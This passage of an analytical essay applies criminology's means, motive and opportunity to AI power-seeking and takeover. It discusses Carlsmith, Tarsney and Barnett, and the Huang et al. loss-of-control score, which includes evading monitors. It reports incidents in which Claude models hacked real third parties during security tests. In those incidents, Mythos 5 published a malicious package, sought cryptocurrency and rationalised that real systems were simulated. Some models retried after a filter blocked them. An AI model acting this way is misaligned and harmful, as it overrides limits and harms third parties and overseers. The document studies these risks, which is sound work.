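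Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives some formal support for treating the two cases differently. He is responding to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He considers agents that maximise expected utility but whose goals are unknown, and shows that their options often cannot be ranked by power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out one and get each of the others with probability 1/3, or raise one to probability 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest should rule out the one it hates, which raises its chance of being happy from 83% to 100%. An agent that likes only one outcome should raise that outcome's probability, which gives it a 50% chance instead of 33%. Without knowing the agent's goals, nobody can say which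 choice gives it more power. But absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, is at least as good as any other position for every such agent, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is a better guide to the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

This does not fully answer Thorstad, because his bank robbery example also assumes that success is certain. An AI with many options can avoid methods it dislikes, but if it cares what happens to people and every available takeover would harm them, having more options does not help, because that concern lowers *A* itself. The disagreement is therefore largely about what AIs will come to value in training, and Thorstad is fairly optimistic about this. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim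 of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer is good evidence that the model understands those reasons, but weaker evidence about what would motivate a much more capable system, since a system with bad motives could give the same answer.

### Getting rich lawfully

Matthew Barnett raised a different objection in the comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. He argued that an AI that wants paperclips could sell its labour, accumulate wealth lawfully and buy a huge number of them. Violent takeover would mean war with humans and with other AIs that stood to lose from it, and war is wasteful and risky compared with trade. He added that almost no one else on Earth fully shares his values, yet the rest of the world has not violently disempowered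 him.

Lawful wealth raises *S* in the formula. Suppose an AI has no scruples and is certain to succeed, and that ruling the world would be worth 100 to it, while trade would get it 95. Takeover is then better by only 5, so it would be a mistake if the war reduced the AI's gains by 6. Barnett can therefore accept that takeover is easy and still deny that it is rational.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that Carlsmith's premise of very easy takeover already rules out the costs and risks Barnett described. He also pointed out that a takeover can be lawful. For example, AIs might lobby politicians to legalise heat pollution, then cover the ocean floor with factories that boil the seas. Barnett thought this example was violent and close to what he had meant to argue against, but conceded that he had not addressed a peaceful handover of power. Carlsmith's definition of rogue behaviour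 includes lawful takeovers that are problematic and that the designers did not intend.

In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, a sequel from September 2025, Carlsmith adopts part of Barnett's idea. He recommends making cooperation more attractive to AIs, and suggests that their decisions may depend on whether they have property and contract rights. Such rewards should work best on AIs that aren't in a strong position to seize power, and on those that want limited or short-term things. An AI content with a small computing cluster is easy to satisfy, but one that wants as many paperclips as possible might demand a large share of the world's resources. The AI must also believe the offer, and researchers have already made false offers to AIs in experiments, which gives later AIs a reason to distrust real ones.

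But a sufficiently dominant AI can get whatever humans offer, and more of it, by taking control. Barnett's 95 would then depend on other parties being strong enough to make trade worthwhile for the AI. So Carlsmith is most hopeful about option control for earlier, weaker AIs, which could help people learn to control the motivations of later ones. He thinks people will probably need a mature science of motivation control by the time they build a full superintelligence.

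## Where the criminological and AI schemes match and where they differ

Carlsmith never mentions means, motive and opportunity in his 2025 essay, though he uses thieves, embezzlers and crime rates as illustrations. The three terms still match his scheme fairly well. The table below applies them to the sales AI that could copy itself to servers nobody monitors.

| Study of crime | AI power-seeking | The sales AI |
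|---|---|---|
| Motive | Motivations | It wants higher sales and somewhat dislikes deceiving its operators |
| Means | Capabilities | It can get past the company's security |
| Opportunity | Environment | Its computer has a connection to the outside servers |
| Guardian | Oversight | A second AI checks its network traffic |
| Target | The power gained | A copy that nobody can switch off |

Carlsmith's "options" combine means with opportunity and add the AI's own picture of both. He explains in a note that the AI uses this picture to work out what it could do, then evaluates the possibilities according to its motivations. The picture can be wrong: if the sales AI doesn't know about the connection, it won't use it, and if it doesn't know about the second AI, it may try to escape and get caught. Detectives tend to leave out the suspect's own picture, although a suspect who didn't know that a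 safe was open was hardly better placed to rob it than one who was in another country. Felson and Clarke come closer to Carlsmith's scheme, because they judge a target from the offender's point of view.

The triad also takes agency for granted, whereas Carlsmith lists it as a condition. A detective can assume that a human suspect is able to make a plan and carry it out, but with an AI this has to be established. Criminologists face the same difficulty with theories that trace crime to what people learn from their associates. Applying these theories to machines presupposes something like agency, intentionality and a capacity to learn, and *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) describes those assumptions as "far from settled". Routine activity theory has less of this problem because it assumes little about the offender's mind.

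### Having a reason and having enough reason

A detective asks whether a suspect had the means, motive and opportunity, and each question has a yes-or-no answer. An office manager can have all three and still not steal the office's money. Carlsmith's account of AI power-seeking also covers the reasons against acting, which here are the manager's reasons for leaving the money alone. Becker's formula in economics and the COM-B model in psychology cover such reasons too, so on this point Carlsmith's account differs only from the detective's scheme.

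Opportunity also comes in degrees. Carlsmith remarks that you could perhaps rob your local drug store and get away with it, but that the difficulty affects whether you would want to try. On a checklist, a 10% and a 99% chance of success might both count as an opportunity.

The means, motive and opportunity checklist works best when an AI could easily take over, because it then clearly has the means and opportunity, and only its motive is in doubt. A weaker system could have all three and still behave in almost any way.

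### Break-ins during security tests

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real third parties' systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must hack a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The safeguards that normally stop Claude from hacking were off, as is standard in such tests.

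Means and opportunity were clear in these incidents, but motive is harder to establish. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Along the way, it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an account. Carlsmith counts resources as a form of power, so the search for cryptocurrency was instrumental convergence on a small scale. But Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise in any of the incidents.

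Anthropic blames recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and biased reasoning, which here meant interpreting evidence to justify carrying on. A driver who speeds through a village to catch a train is reckless in much the same sense, since he doesn't want to hurt anyone. An investigator looking for an AI that wanted power for its own sake would have cleared all four models. In Carlsmith's terms, the models had modest ambition, but their inhibitions were too weak.

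Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. If it believed this, it was in the position James Lewis claimed to be in when he said he didn't know what was in the parcel. Anthropic largely accepted this explanation in July, but said in September that it should not have relied on the models' own statements to make such strong claims about what they believed.

Anthropic restarted its models from chosen points in the record, changed the evidence in front of them and observed what they did, whereas a detective cannot rerun a burglary with the circumstances changed. Anthropic also showed each piece of evidence from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly concluded that the evidence came from real systems in only about 1% of its actions.

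In another test, researchers added stronger signs that the target was real just before the model committed to uploading the package. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

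These results fit awkwardly with Carlsmith's distinction, in which an AI's picture of the world supplies its options and its motivations determine which one it chooses, because Mythos 5's drive to finish the task seems to have distorted its picture of the world. It is unclear whether the model was deceiving itself, in any sense that applies to a language model. Anthropic's tools for examining its internal states found only weak hints of unspoken doubt.

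Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and assumed that it had permission. In reruns, more evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced how often the model kept interacting with the company's site from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model had an inhibition against unauthorised hacking but had hardly ever considered whether it applied.

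The other two models had lost access to their assigned targets. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault had disabled the command for doing so. An internal research model went looking for its missing target and ended up attacking unrelated third parties. When Anthropic reran that case with a clear way to stop without penalty, the model abandoned the task every time within four turns of finding the target gone. Unlike the triad, Carlsmith's comparison includes what else the agent could have done, and in the rerun a better alternative was enough to change the outcome.

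### Opportunities that the agent creates

The young man in the alley would probably have gone home if the gate and the door had been locked. Much of the evidence against wholesale displacement concerns offenders like him, who take only easy opportunities.

Mythos 5 was more persistent. It settled on its plan within its first 70 actions, then took about 1,300 more to publish the package, largely because it kept failing to register an account. An agent that can work through obstacles like this can use its means to create opportunity, so a safety plan cannot treat the two as separate. Carlsmith's best guess is that even a system that only just qualifies as superintelligent could easily escape the strongest containment available today.

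Anthropic's reruns also serve as small studies of displacement. After the explicit statement closed off Mythos 5's original route, the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns. When researchers showed the research model unambiguous evidence that its surroundings were real, it left the real systems alone but always looked for simulated ones. This is still risky, because a model that keeps searching is likely to mistake a real system for a simulated one eventually.

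Anthropic also tested a filter that blocks dangerous actions. After a block, Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again, whereas Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. The research model rarely resumed its attack after a block, though the filter would have blocked only 7% of its actions. These limited tests suggest that how much displacement to expect depends on the model.

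The effect of reminders wore off quickly. A message restating which systems were off limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Felson and Clarke would probably have classed such a message, like roadside speed displays, as a way of removing excuses.

The owner of an AI also has less freedom to remove opportunities than a householder does. The couple in the terraced house can lock their back door with almost no inconvenience. As Carlsmith notes, a company could keep a superintelligence locked in a box if it had no use for it. But to get any work out of it, the company must give it ways to affect the world. An office has the same problem with its bookkeeper, who can't do her job without the combination to the safe.

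### Suspects who are copies of one another

In the Opus 4.7 incident, the model mistook the same real company for the fictional target in four separate runs of the same exercise, and attacked it each time. Anthropic found no evidence that the four copies had coordinated, and they did not need to, because copies of one model are apt to make the same mistake.

Means and motive help detectives narrow down suspects because people differ in both. One suspect may have debts, for example, while another knows the combination to the safe. Copies of an AI model share their capabilities and mostly share their motivations, so only opportunity can distinguish them. This similarity also matters when AIs guard one another. A neighbor is a useful guardian against burglary partly because he doesn't share the burglar's need for money, but a model guarding against its own copy would mostly share that copy's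 motivations.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that any given AI would go rogue if it could, and that a company has five AIs check one another's work. If their motivations are independent, the chance that all five would go rogue is 1 in 100,000. If they are copies with identical motivations, it is 1 in 10. But independence also raises the chance that at least one would go rogue from 10% to about 41%. Copies are therefore more dangerous than independent AIs if a takeover needs all five, but less dangerous if one AI can do the damage alone.

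Carlsmith expects some of this correlation to extend to successive generations of a model and even to models that different companies train in similar ways. He also gives reasons it may be incomplete. Each copy might want power for itself, like the clones of a psychopathic egoist, so their goals would conflict even though they had the same kind of motive. Copies also respond to their circumstances, as Anthropic found when separate copies of Mythos 5 recognised evidence that the original had explained away.

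Opportunities can also be correlated. A war or a natural disaster might make power-seeking more likely to succeed for many AIs at once, and an attempt by one AI might prompt others to join in, hoping for a share of the power.

### Motives that training shapes

Cohen and Felson took motivated offenders as given. This suits a householder, who can fit a lock but can't change a burglar's motives. An AI company has more influence over its models' motivations, because its own training produces them.

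Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One of them practised on a few impossible tasks, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure without trying to get round the obstacle. The company suspected that these tasks made the model lazy. Its employees found the version trained without them much more usable, and the company chose that version. It now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

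In a later experiment, Anthropic took a half-trained Mythos 5 and continued its training with a wider range of such exercises. This version and the finished Mythos 5 both started at about 5.2 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is the most biased. The experimental version's average fell to about 2.8, and the finished model's fell to about 4.1. Parents also try to shape motives, but they can't raise the same child in two ways and compare the results, as developers can with a model.

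Training can make motives worse too. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in flawed environments that rewarded cheating. This version carried out a simulated attack on the AI company Hugging Face in 38% of runs. None of the eight ordinary Claude models given the same test did.

Newer models behave better than Mythos 5, but still not well. In simulated exercises designed to provoke the same misconduct, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly concluding that the situation was simulated, so it is difficult to predict what they would do in a real one. Anthropic did not find a root cause for the biased reasoning, so it can apparently reduce the tendency without fully understanding its source.

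### Multiplying motive, capability and evasion

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, turned a version of the triad into a number. They cite Cohen and Felson and the behaviour change wheel, and they note that 2026 risk reports from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and from Anthropic also use means, motive and opportunity. Their loss-of-control score is

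$$\text{LoC} = M \times C \times E$$

where *M* is misaligned motive, *C* is the capability to do harm and *E* is the ability to evade monitoring, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Each factor is an average of several measures. For motive these are curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, sycophancy and a bias in favour of AI over humans. A model that scores 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 on the three factors gets 0.12. The models tested scored between 0.06 and 0.17.

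Huang and colleagues gave 29 tests to 13 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models had overtaken by the time the paper appeared. They then ran each model through 400 simulated cases, with 20 variations on each of 20 scenarios. A case counted as a failure only if the model did the harmful thing and an AI monitor missed it. The correlation between models' test scores and their average failure rates was 0.84. When they compared models scenario by scenario, using only the traits each scenario was meant to involve, the correlation was 0.57.

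Capability alone does not explain the results. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, but Gemini failed more often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its stronger tendency to evade monitoring. With only 13 models, the true correlation across models could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.54 and 0.95, even if the models were independent. They are not fully independent, because five belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

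Multiplying has the advantage that a zero on any factor makes the whole score zero, just as a detective rules out a suspect who lacks means, motive or opportunity. But it also assumes that halving any factor halves the risk, whatever the other two are. In Carlsmith's account, a small change may not affect what an AI does, or it may tip the AI from one choice to the other. Huang and colleagues do not compare the product with alternatives such as a sum, so their correlations show that the three factors together are informative, but not that multiplying is the right way to combine them.

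Unlike COM-B, the formula also treats the factors as if they did not affect one another. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their score leaves out such interactions, and their data contain a likely example of one. When they switched on extended reasoning in three Qwen models, the motive scores rose by 18% to 33%, and the capability scores generally rose too.

*E* also doesn't quite match opportunity, because it measures how good a model is at avoiding a guardian, which belongs with means. Opportunity in the ordinary sense is part of the scenario, which is the same for every model. Some measures of motive are also questionable. One of the two curiosity tests counts how often a model asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous, which a careful assistant should usually do.

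The simulated cases raise a more serious doubt, because their prompts often supply the harmful aim. In one, a model that analyses security threats has instructions to keep a secret copy of malware that its user wants destroyed. In another, the model has orders to support a laboratory director's extreme ambitions. A model that complies may have no harmful motive of its own. Likewise, in the prosecution's account of the Lewis case, the reason for wanting the couple dead was Tatlay's.

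An AI that obeys orders like these is dangerous, but it is not rogue in Carlsmith's sense if it is only following instructions, as it was designed to do. Preventing the harm might then depend more on controlling who can give the orders than on changing the AI's motives.

Huang and colleagues tried changing motives by retraining a Qwen model to be less sycophantic, less protective of itself and less biased towards AI. Its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%. This is some evidence that motives matter, but a less sycophantic model may also be less willing to obey a bad instruction, which could account for part of the fall. Running the same scenarios with the harmful aim removed from the prompts would help to separate the two explanations.
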